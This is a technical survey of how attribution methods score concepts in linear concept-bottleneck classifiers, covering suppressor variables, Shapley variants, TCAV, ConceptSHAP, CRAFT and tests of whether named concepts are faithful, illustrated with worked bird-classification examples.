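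In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) used algebra instead of an experiment. For one informative feature and one suppressor with correlated noise, they derived the best possible linear classifier and the score that each method would give the suppressor.

| Non-zero score for the suppressor | Zero score for the suppressor |
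|---|---|
| Gradient (the weight) | Pattern |
| Integrated gradients | PatternAttribution (weight times pattern) |
| SHAP, a method based on Shapley values | FIRM (how much the average output varies with the feature) |
| LIME | M-plot (the average output at each value of the feature) |
| Permutation importance (loss of accuracy after shuffling) | Weight times correlation with the label |
| Counterfactuals (the smallest change that alters the prediction) | |

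The methods on the right all account for how the features vary together in the data. Most of those on the left measure how the model's output changes when a feature changes separately from the others. An ordinary contribution also belongs on the left, because the suppressor's weight is not zero.

Pratt's measure, the last entry on the right, gives a suppressor zero because the suppressor's correlation with the label is zero. Wilming and colleagues count this as a success, but it violates a criterion in Grömping's 2007 paper that every variable with a non-zero weight should receive a non-zero share. LMG satisfies that criterion. If the signal and the noise in the first brain example have equal variance, x_1 alone explains half of the label's variance, x_2 alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. LMG therefore gives x_1 an average gain of 0.75 and the suppressor x_2 an average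 gain of 0.25.

### Truth about the model and truth about the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) build on these results to criticize the field more broadly. They argue that researchers usually invent an explanation algorithm first and look for uses afterwards, without defining what a correct explanation would be. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and then test methods on data for which the right answer is known.

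One formal requirement they propose, the statistical association property, is that a method may give a feature a significant non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They consider this necessary for several common uses of explanations, including checking a model against expert knowledge and making scientific discoveries. They extend the criticism to linear models and to explanations based on concepts, so it also applies to a concept bottleneck model with a linear label predictor.

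Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical example. A disease marker may have a different normal level in men and women, even though the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex has a high score may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

A natural reply is that the score correctly describes the model. The model does use the patient's sex, and changing only that input would change its output. A score of zero would mislead a developer who wanted to remove unused inputs, since deleting the suppressor would make the predictions worse. On this view, the mistake is to read the score as describing the disease rather than the model. Wilming and colleagues accept this distinction. They define the features that influence a linear model separately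 from those associated with the label, and place a suppressor only in the first group.

The contribution of −0.3 for evening light correctly gives the effect of editing that activation, but not the effect of changing the light itself. If a user sets the activation for evening light to 0 and leaves yellow underparts at 0.9, the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the sun goes behind a cloud instead, both activations fall by 0.3 and the prediction stays at 0.6. Haufe and colleagues give a similar example, in which the model's output stays the same when the suppressor and the other input change together, and they question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor.

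This matters when a model has a weight for a protected attribute. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model might use an applicant's sex as evidence about future performance, or to remove the influence of sex from another input. A regulator would want to treat these cases very differently, but both can produce a non-zero contribution. Telling them apart requires knowing how the inputs and the outcome are related in the data.

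The table compares the measures for the yellow belly in the first example and for a suppressor. The suppressor's contribution comes from the evening-light photograph, and its other values come from the first brain example with equal variances.

| Measure | What it describes | Yellow belly | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | How the prediction changes when only this activation rises by one unit | −0.74 | −1 |
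| Contribution | How much this activation adds to one prediction, compared with a baseline | −1.11 | −0.3 |
| Correlation with the label | Whether the concept and the label tend to occur together | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pattern | Whether the concept and the model's output tend to rise together | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pratt's share | The concept's part of R² when the shared term is split equally | −64% | 0% |
| LMG share | The concept's average gain in R² over all orders of entry, as a share of the total | 28% | 25% |

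The weight and the contribution are the right measures for a user who wants to know what will happen after correcting an activation. An ornithologist checking whether the model agrees with what is known about Orioles also needs the correlation or the pattern. When that measure's sign differs from the weight's, as it does for the yellow belly, the negative bar describes how the model combines its concepts, not a fact about the bird.

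## How do the scores compare with other attribution methods?

Other attribution methods, which also score how much each input contributed to a prediction, often disagree with one another on deep networks. But on a single linear class logit, the best-known ones all give either the weight or a contribution measured from some baseline.

### The formulas for one linear logit

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation c_j is the rate at which the logit changes when c_j changes and the other activations stay fixed. For a linear logit, this rate is the weight w_j. Multiplying it by the activation gives w_j c_j, which is both the gradient times input score and the LRP-0 score.

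Three more methods compare the photograph with a baseline in which concept j has the activation m_j. All three give w_j (c_j − m_j):

- *Integrated gradients* moves the activations in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph's values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance c_j − m_j. The gradient is w_j at every point on the line.
- *DeepLIFT* works backwards from the output like LRP, but divides up the change in the logit since the baseline instead of the logit itself. Concept j's share of that change is w_j (c_j − m_j) divided by the sum of these terms for all concepts. The sum equals the change in the logit, so the two cancel.
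- *Occlusion* sets one activation to its baseline value and records how far the logit falls. No other term changes.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. To apply them here, treat the concepts as the players and the logit as the winnings, and reveal the photograph's activations one at a time. For each concept that is still hidden, draw values from the training images, independently of the concepts already revealed. If S is the set of revealed concepts, the average logit is

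v(S) = b + Σ_(i in S) w_i c_i + Σ_(i not in S) w_i mean_i

Revealing concept j replaces w_j mean_j with w_j c_j, so the average logit changes by w_j (c_j − mean_j). The Shapley value is this change averaged over every order in which the concepts can be revealed. For a linear logit, the change is the same in every order, so the Shapley value is w_j (c_j − mean_j).

The table applies these formulas to the Oriole's logit, with 0.5 as an example of a baseline.

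| Method | Formula | Yellow underparts | Striped wing | Grey bill | Blue crown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | w | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | wc | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion | w(c − baseline) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values, independent sampling | w(c − mean) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

With a baseline of zero, the third row would match the second. With the training mean as the baseline, it would match the fourth.

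*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It compares gradient times input, LRP's epsilon rule, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion by testing whether the scores of any n inputs add up to the drop in the output when those inputs are set to zero. All five methods meet this condition for every n on a linear model, where they are equivalent, but none meets it for every n on a non-linear model. The result can matter in practice even for neural networks, since all five methods gave equivalent scores for a shallow film-review classifier that behaved almost linearly.

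The gradient corresponds to a weight, while the other scores correspond to contributions. Ancona and colleagues compare the gradient to the return on each dollar invested, and the other scores to how much of the final capital came from each investment.

Oikarinen and colleagues measure their standardised contributions from the training mean, so these are also Shapley values with independent sampling. For the final layer alone, the bars in their charts are exact SHAP values. SHAP is the best-known method for applying Shapley values to machine learning, and the paper contrasts its explanations with SHAP's because SHAP relies on approximations that are not always accurate. That criticism is fair when SHAP is used to explain a whole network from its pixels.

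### Shapley values when concepts are correlated

The original definition of SHAP accounts for correlations between concepts, which independent sampling ignores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values by conditional expectations, so hidden concepts take their expected values given the revealed ones. Assuming independence is optional and simplifies the calculation. A chart labelled "SHAP" may therefore show either version, and the two can disagree even for a linear model.

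In the earlier regression, yellow underparts and yellow belly have a correlation of 2/3. Their weights are 0.6 and 0, so yellow belly does not affect the prediction. The model predicts 0.9 for an Oriole with a standardised activation of 1.5 for both concepts, and 0 for an average bird.

If we reveal the belly first, the expected activation for the underparts becomes 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, so the expected prediction rises from 0 to 0.6. Revealing the underparts then adds 0.3. If we reveal the underparts first, they add 0.9 and the belly adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are 0.6 for the underparts and 0.3 for the belly, so the belly gets a third of the credit even though its weight is zero.

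The table adds the case in which the correlation is 0.9 and the belly's weight is negative.

| Correlation | Concept | Weight | Independent Shapley value | Conditional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Yellow underparts | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | Yellow belly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | Yellow underparts | 1.26 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | Yellow belly | −0.74 | −1.11 | 0.24 |

In the second case, the belly counts against the Oriole in one version and in favour of it in the other.

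Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so the independent Shapley value of body mass index was zero. Its conditional Shapley value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model did use. They point out that this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute, although simpler tests of correlation could do that too.

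They argue that the right version depends on the purpose, and they tested each version on a task that suited it. For the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the independent version. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear model's log odds by exactly the independent Shapley value.

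The second task was to find the causes of an outcome. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. A lasso tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes.

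Adding a squared penalty to the model spread its weights over correlated genes, and the independent version then worked about as well as the conditional one. Fitting the penalized model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Concept models with sparse final layers use a penalty much like the lasso's, so a concept with no bar in the chart may be just as closely associated with the label as one with a long bar.

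According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent version for almost all uses, because the conditional version treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk. They object that the independent version evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores, such as the +1.89 and −1.11 in the table.

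A third option, the causal score, depends on why two features are correlated. For the linear models in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), it equals the independent score if the features are correlated only because of a common cause, and the conditional score if they influence each other. The two yellow concepts fit the first case, since neither colour causes the other.

### Explaining the probability instead of the logit

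The methods also give different scores when applied to the Oriole's probability, because softmax is not linear. With two labels, the probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Only yellow underparts (−0.45) and the striped wing (1.2) contribute to that difference.

If all the activations were zero, the Oriole's probability would be 50 per cent, but for the actual photograph it is 67.9 per cent. The table shows how each method accounts for the probability in percentage points, with a baseline of zero.

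| Method | Yellow underparts | Striped wing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −9.8 | 26.1 | 16.3 |
| Occlusion | −8.9 | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | −10.8 | 28.7 | 17.9 |
| Shapley values | −10.0 | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| LRP-0 | −40.8 | 108.7 | 67.9 |

Only the scores from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values add up to the actual rise of 17.9 points. Occlusion removes each concept while the other is still present, so its scores do not have to add up to the total change.

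LRP-0 divides the whole probability among the concepts, including the 50 per cent that would remain without any of them, and gives the wing more than 100 points. Each score is the concept's contribution times the probability, divided by the difference between the logits. The scores become enormous when the two labels are nearly tied, as they do with a logit near zero. Ancona and colleagues saw this problem in networks with sigmoid units, where LRP's epsilon rule concentrated the scores on a few inputs. This is a good reason to start LRP from the logit rather than the probability.

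### Adding a non-linear layer

Some label predictors have a hidden layer, like the one Koh and colleagues used to grade arthritis. Suppose a striped wing supports the Oriole only if the bird is also yellow. A hidden unit could represent this by adding the two concepts' activations, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. If the unit's weight for the Oriole is 3, the unit adds 3 × (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 2.1 to the Oriole's logit.

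| Method, with a baseline of zero | Yellow underparts | Striped wing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Occlusion | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 1.11 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| Shapley values | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

Removing either concept switches the unit off, so occlusion assigns each the full 2.1. Shapley values split the 2.1 equally because neither concept has any effect without the other. Integrated gradients gives slightly more to the underparts because their activation is higher. LRP-0 assigns the missing −3.0 to the unit's bias.

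Every row is correct, but a single number per concept cannot show that the 2.1 depends on having both concepts. This problem does not arise in a linear label predictor.

### TCAV counts images

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) scores a concept for a whole class, and works on networks that have no concept layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe these steps:

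1. Collect images of a concept, such as stripes, and some random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The direction from "random" to "stripes" is the concept activation vector, v.
3. For each image of a class, such as zebras, calculate how the class logit changes when the activations move slightly in the direction v. This is the dot product of the logit's gradient with v.
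4. Report the fraction of the images for which the result is positive.

According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a score near 1 means a concept's influence is mostly positive, a score near 0 means it is mostly negative, and 0.5 means it is neutral. Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5.

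The gradient of a linear logit is the same for every image, so the result in step 3 is positive for all of the images or for none of them. The score can therefore only be 1 or 0. In the bird model, where each concept already has its own activation, TCAV would give the Oriole a score of 1 for yellow underparts, striped wing and grey bill, and 0 for blue crown. The score shows only whether the weight is positive, so a concept with a weight of zero would also score 0, the same as one that counts strongly against the label.

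An average over several vectors can still fall between 0 and 1. If it is 0.8, the concept raised the logit for 80 per cent of the vectors, not 80 per cent of the photographs. The score therefore depends heavily on the quality of the vectors. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), vectors from a widely used type of classifier pointed in the wrong direction and could produce arbitrary scores, even for a concept that did not affect the model.

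An alternative is to report the size of the change as well as its sign, as *CEBaB* (2022) does for language models, but the size depends on how the network scales its activations. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the output is 0.1 times one concept plus 1 times another. If a hidden layer stores the first concept at a hundredth of its size, TCAV's formula gives the concepts sensitivities of 10 and 1, which reverses their order. Dividing by the squared length of the concept vector instead of its length corrects this. Bai and colleagues say such extreme scaling is probably rare in trained networks.

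### ConceptSHAP divides up accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply Shapley values to a different total. They first measure how much of a classifier's accuracy a set of concepts can reproduce:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

ConceptSHAP measures the accuracy using only the concepts by training a small network to reconstruct the classifier's internal activations from the concept scores, then feeding the reconstruction through the rest of the classifier. A concept's ConceptSHAP score is the average amount it adds to completeness, which is based on this accuracy, over every order of adding the concepts. This resembles the LMG method for regression, with accuracy in place of R².

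For example, suppose chance accuracy is 50 per cent and the full model's accuracy is 90 per cent. The striped wing alone gives 80 per cent, yellow underparts alone give 70 per cent, and both together give 90 per cent. The completeness scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 1. The wing adds 0.75 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.625. The same calculation gives the underparts 0.375.

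ConceptSHAP measures accuracy, so it can credit concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe a label that depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Predicting the label without even one of them is no better than guessing, so each concept gets an equal share of the completeness.

ConceptSHAP does not show the direction or size of a concept's effect on a prediction. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a film-review classifier and tested them by appending typical phrases for each concept to reviews. Before the phrases were added, the average predicted score was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

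| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, too | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfect, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP score, but concept 1 lowers the prediction far more. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps identify mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 misses. The four scores add up to 0.90, but by definition they should add up to the reported completeness of 0.97.

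### CRAFT measures variance

*CRAFT* (2022) finds concepts in an image classifier and ranks them by total Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output depends on each input. It multiplies each concept's activation by a separate random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and records the output. Repeating this many times gives the output's total variance. A concept's index is the average variance that remains when the other concepts' random numbers are held fixed, divided by the total variance.

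The index includes the concept's interactions with other concepts as well as its own effect, so in a non-linear network the indices can add up to more than 1. On a linear logit there are no interactions, and the index has a simple formula:

index_j = (w_j c_j)² / Σ_i (w_i c_i)²

For the Oriole, squaring the contributions gives yellow underparts 80 per cent of the total, the striped wing 16 per cent, and the grey bill and the blue crown 2 per cent each. Yellow underparts make up only 56 per cent of the sum of absolute contributions, but squaring exaggerates the largest term. Squaring also removes the signs, so the bill and the crown get the same score even though their contributions have opposite signs.

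For deep networks, the indices have an advantage over TCAV because they measure the size of an effect. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the indices identified important concepts better in deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images.

### Deletion tests and the last layer

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat all of these scores as attribution methods applied to concepts instead of pixels. They worked out what each method gives when only a linear layer follows the concepts:

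- The gradient gives the weight, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
- Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion rank concepts by their contributions.
- RISE, which averages the output over random masks, gives half the contribution plus a constant, so its ranking is the same.
- VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies, gives zero for every concept because the gradient never changes.

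They also proved that the methods that rank concepts by contribution are optimal in two tests. The deletion test sets concepts to zero, from the most to the least important, and a faster drop in the logit scores better. The insertion test starts with every concept at zero and adds them back. Ranking by contribution is optimal because removing the largest terms of a sum first lowers the total fastest. For the Oriole, deleting concepts in order of contribution lowers the logit from 3.0 to 1.2, then 0.4, then 0.1, and deleting the blue crown last raises it to 0.4. Deleting them by the magnitude of their weights would remove the blue crown first and raise the logit to 3.3.

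The proof depends on replacing each concept with zero. If the test used the training mean instead, the best deletion order would be the underparts, the crown, the wing and the bill, and Shapley values with independent sampling would be optimal. A deletion test therefore cannot show which baseline is right. The proof also holds only for the logit, not the probability, which rises when the underparts are removed.

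Fel and colleagues tested eight methods at four depths of a ResNet-50 image classifier. The scores were more faithful near the end of the network, which supports measuring concepts just before the final layer.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, extended exact contributions to earlier layers. Their model has two unusual components:

- A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few concepts from a list of 8,192 or 16,384. The rest of the network receives only this combination, so nothing bypasses the concepts.
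- The remaining layers have no biases, and each one multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input.

Together, these make every logit an exact sum of concept contributions. In one example, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3 per cent of the logit for "school bus". Accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 per cent lower than for the same kind of network without the autoencoder.

The sum means less here than in a linear label predictor, because each concept's weight depends on the image. Removing one concept can change the weights of the others, so removing a concept that contributes 2 may not lower the logit by 2. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested their scores by removing concepts. Removing those with the largest contributions lowered the top logit and overall accuracy faster than removing those chosen using gradients or Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers.

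At one of these layers, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts contributed to every decision, much as a bias does. The advantage remained when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues protected them from deletion, which makes the result more convincing.

### Choosing a method

For a linear label predictor, the choice depends on which change or comparison the user has in mind:

| Question | Suitable score |
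|---|---|
| How sensitive is the logit to this activation? | Gradient: w |
| What happens to the logit if I correct this activation? | Occlusion, with the corrected value as the baseline |
| Why is this logit different from an average bird's? | Shapley values with independent sampling: w(c − mean) |
| Why this label and not another? | Any of the above, applied to the difference between the two logits |
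| How does learning this concept's value change the expected prediction? | Conditional Shapley values |
| How much of the model's accuracy depends on this concept? | ConceptSHAP |

The first four need only the weights, the activations and the training means, so they can be calculated exactly, and estimating them by random sampling only adds error. Conditional Shapley values also require a model of how the concepts vary together, and ConceptSHAP requires repeated tests of accuracy. TCAV and Sobol indices are more useful for non-linear networks, where no single weight describes a concept's effect.

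## Does a high score show that the model uses the named concept?

In the worked example, the activation for yellow underparts is 0.9, and it adds exactly 1.8 to the Oriole's logit. The model recognised the bird partly by its yellow underparts only if that activation measures yellow underparts, which the sum doesn't guarantee. An encoder could produce the same 0.9 from the shape of the bird's head.

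### Scores that add up

The arithmetical claim is useful because it does not hold for many concept explanations. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven methods, including CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, that find concepts inside an ordinary image classifier and score their importance. For each label, they multiplied every concept's activation by its importance and summed the results to estimate the class logit. They then compared the estimated probabilities with the classifier's own. Their error measure is half the sum of the absolute differences over all labels, so 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap.

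They first checked this measure on explanations of known quality. When the explanation was the classifier's own last layer, the error was 0. Making the importances random raised the error to 0.86, and making the concepts random too raised it to 0.88. An older measure, which trains a small network to reconstruct the classifier's internal activations from the concepts, failed the same check. In one version, the reconstructed activations led to the classifier's original top label for 9 per cent of images with the perfect explanation and 98 per cent with the fully random one.

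The table shows their results for a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per label.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top label as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. This is a little harsh on CRAFT and ConceptSHAP. CRAFT's scores are shares of variance and ConceptSHAP's are shares of accuracy, so neither should be expected to add up to a logit. But a user who sees only activations and importances has no other obvious way to combine them.

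A linear label predictor would have an error of 0 once the bias is included, because its weights and activations are the model's final calculation. The error would still be 0 if someone shuffled all the concept names.

### Leakage

An activation can match its concept and still carry other information. Suppose an encoder gives yellow underparts an activation of 0.95 for orioles and 0.85 for tanagers, and both birds have them. Both values round to "present", so the encoder's concept accuracy is perfect. If the Oriole class has a weight of 20 for this concept and a bias of −18, its logit is +1 for the oriole and −1 for the tanager. A chart would show contributions of 19 and 17 from yellow underparts. But only the gap of 0.1 between the activations separates the two birds, and that gap has nothing to do with whether the underparts are yellow. If a user changes the tanager's activation from 0.85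 to 1, which correctly describes the bird, the Oriole logit rises from −1 to +2.

This extra information is leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If c_j is the activation, t_j the true annotation and y the label, there are two kinds:

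task leakage: I(c_j; y) > I(t_j; y)

leakage between concepts: I(c_j; t_i) > I(t_j; t_i)

They illustrate both with an artificial task that has two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if at least one of them is present. In a jointly trained model with little weight on the concept error, the first concept's activation came to resemble the label more than the concept itself. Even when the first concept was absent, its activation showed whether the second was present.

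Their list of causes includes incomplete concept sets, weak training on the concepts and a label predictor of the wrong form. The last cause matters for linear models because, under joint training, one of the activations can come to encode an interaction that the linear layer cannot represent. Using a simple sum makes the contributions easy to read, but it can therefore make the activations harder to interpret.

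*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raised its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage results from the training objective, which rewards each activation for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, an activation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

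Almudévar and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model on computer-generated scenes of an object in a room. The label was the object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size. The model predicted both the concepts and the shape with 100 per cent accuracy, although colour and size provide almost no information about shape. When the researchers added a strong penalty for information beyond the concepts, concept accuracy stayed at 100 per cent but shape accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Most of the original model's success at predicting shape therefore depended on this extra information, known as leakage. Contributions calculated from such a model would attribute its shape predictions to concepts such as colour.

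### Random concepts can work too

Training isn't even necessary for this to happen. *VLG-CBM* includes a proof, its Theorem 4.1, that meaningless concepts can replace meaningful ones. Many concept models take d features from a trained image network and calculate each concept activation as a weighted sum of them. Suppose the weights in those sums are random numbers. The theorem asks how well a linear label predictor on k such concepts can reproduce a linear classifier that uses the features directly, with weights w. On average over the random draws, the smallest possible squared error is

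error ≤ V (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

error = 0 if k ≥ d

V is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The bound falls linearly as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

A case with two features shows why. Let the original logit be 3a_1 − a_2, and let the random concepts be a_1 + a_2 and a_1 − a_2. Then

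3a_1 − a_2 = 1 × (a_1 + a_2) + 2 × (a_1 − a_2)

so weights of 1 and 2 recover the logit for every image. We could name the first concept "yellow underparts" and the second "striped wing". With a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 0.5, the chart would show contributions of 1.5 and 1.0, which add up exactly to the logit of 2.5. The explanation would be arithmetically perfect and entirely fictional.

The theorem shows that high accuracy cannot prove that trained concepts are meaningful, although they may still be meaningful. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that fewer than d random concepts can be enough. If the features of real images vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts can recover them exactly. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, models with named concepts did about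 as well as models with the same number of random ones.

### The Number of Effective Concepts

*VLG-CBM* proposes limiting how many concepts each label can use. Its Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per label:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_k Σ_j [1 if w_kj ≠ 0, otherwise 0]

where C is the number of labels. Random directions each contain a little of everything, so reproducing a classifier usually takes many of them. A meaningful concept should be useful by itself. The table gives the accuracy of three models with an NEC of 5. CLIP, the source of the features in the first four rows, is a network trained to match images with text.

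| Images | Features from | Random concepts | Oikarinen and colleagues' method | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, the limit separates random concepts from trained ones. In the last row, however, random directions identified 68.9 per cent of the birds with five concepts per species, 15 points more than the named concepts of Oikarinen and colleagues. This is probably because the network had already learned to recognise bird species, so its features separate them in almost any direction. A low NEC makes high accuracy harder to reach with meaningless concepts, but still possible.

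### Replacing the learned weights

A more direct test uses a fixed label predictor, which cannot adapt to the concept activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images, each showing one object with a known shape, colour and texture. Each label is a combination such as "red striped square", so the correct rule from concepts to labels is known. They trained concept layers on the fixed features of an image network, using concept labels of varying quality. They compared a label predictor trained on the resulting activations with one that applies the correct rule.

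| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained label predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| DINOv3 (image-text model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

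The trained label predictors were almost perfect in every row, even when the activations barely matched the concepts they were named after. With the object detector's labels, the correct rule did little better than guessing, which would score about 3 per cent. Concept accuracy was much higher, at 85 per cent, but an encoder can score well on this measure by rarely detecting anything, because most concepts are absent from any one image.

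Random errors did little harm because they cancel out during training, but systematic errors don't cancel out. If an automatic labeller marks "boat" whenever an image contains water, the encoder learns to detect water under the label "boat".

The last row comes from the method of *VLG-CBM*, which did best in the NEC comparison. The two results are compatible because the detector learned from natural photographs and did poorly on geometric shapes on a white background, so its result here is weak evidence of how well it labels birds. The pattern in the third column does apply to other datasets, since a trained label predictor can hide bad concepts on any of them.

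### Where the encoder looks

For images, we can also check whether a concept's activation depends on the right pixels. Furby and colleagues applied LRP to the encoders of their four bird models. In a photograph of a Bewick's Wren, the relevance for each concept generally spread over the whole bird, and the eyes often stood out whatever the concept was. In the independent model, the relevance maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked alike, which suggests that the encoder used the same features for both.

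They measured the problem with a test they call the distance pointing game. For each concept, they found the most relevant pixel in the map and measured its distance from the point where annotators had marked that part of the bird. With LRP, the average distance was around 100 pixels, in images only 299 pixels wide. With integrated gradients, it was about a third larger. However, the plain gradient did about as well as LRP, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer LRP.

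A miss could be the fault of the attribution method instead of the encoder. A later experiment makes that less likely. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, generated images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the label was the rank of the hand in poker. They made three sets of 10,000 images:

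- In *random cards*, any three of the 52 cards could appear together.
- In *poker cards*, the combinations also varied, but each type of hand was equally common.
- In *class-level poker cards*, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards.

For the first two sets, LRP assigned 70 to 80 per cent of the positive relevance to the correct card for most concepts. For an ordinary network trained without concepts, the figure was 30 to 40 per cent, about what an even split between three cards would give. LRP can therefore find the right region when the encoder uses it.

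With fixed hands, most concepts failed the test, although concept accuracy was 99.99 per cent, the highest of the three. The two of hearts and the four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, always together, so the encoder could detect either one from the other. The two clear successes, the four of clubs and the four of spades, each appeared in two different hands, but so did some of the cards that failed.

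The bird data have the same structure as the fixed hands, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. Varied combinations and accurate labels for each image remove much of the ambiguity, at least for playing cards. The results for chest x-rays were mixed. Training with labels for individual images produced maps that differed between concepts, while training with fixed combinations produced nearly identical ones. But even the best concepts had less than 40 per cent of their positive relevance inside the regions that radiologists had marked. Many of the training labels were probably wrong, because software had extracted them from written reports.

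### An audit of the bird benchmark

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the accuracy on the bird data the concepts can explain. They trained classifiers only on people's annotations of the photographs. The best one reached 37.5 per cent accuracy, while concept bottleneck models usually exceed 70 per cent. The lower figure is not a strict limit, because a single online worker annotated each photograph and yes-or-no answers leave out degrees of evidence that an encoder can detect, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

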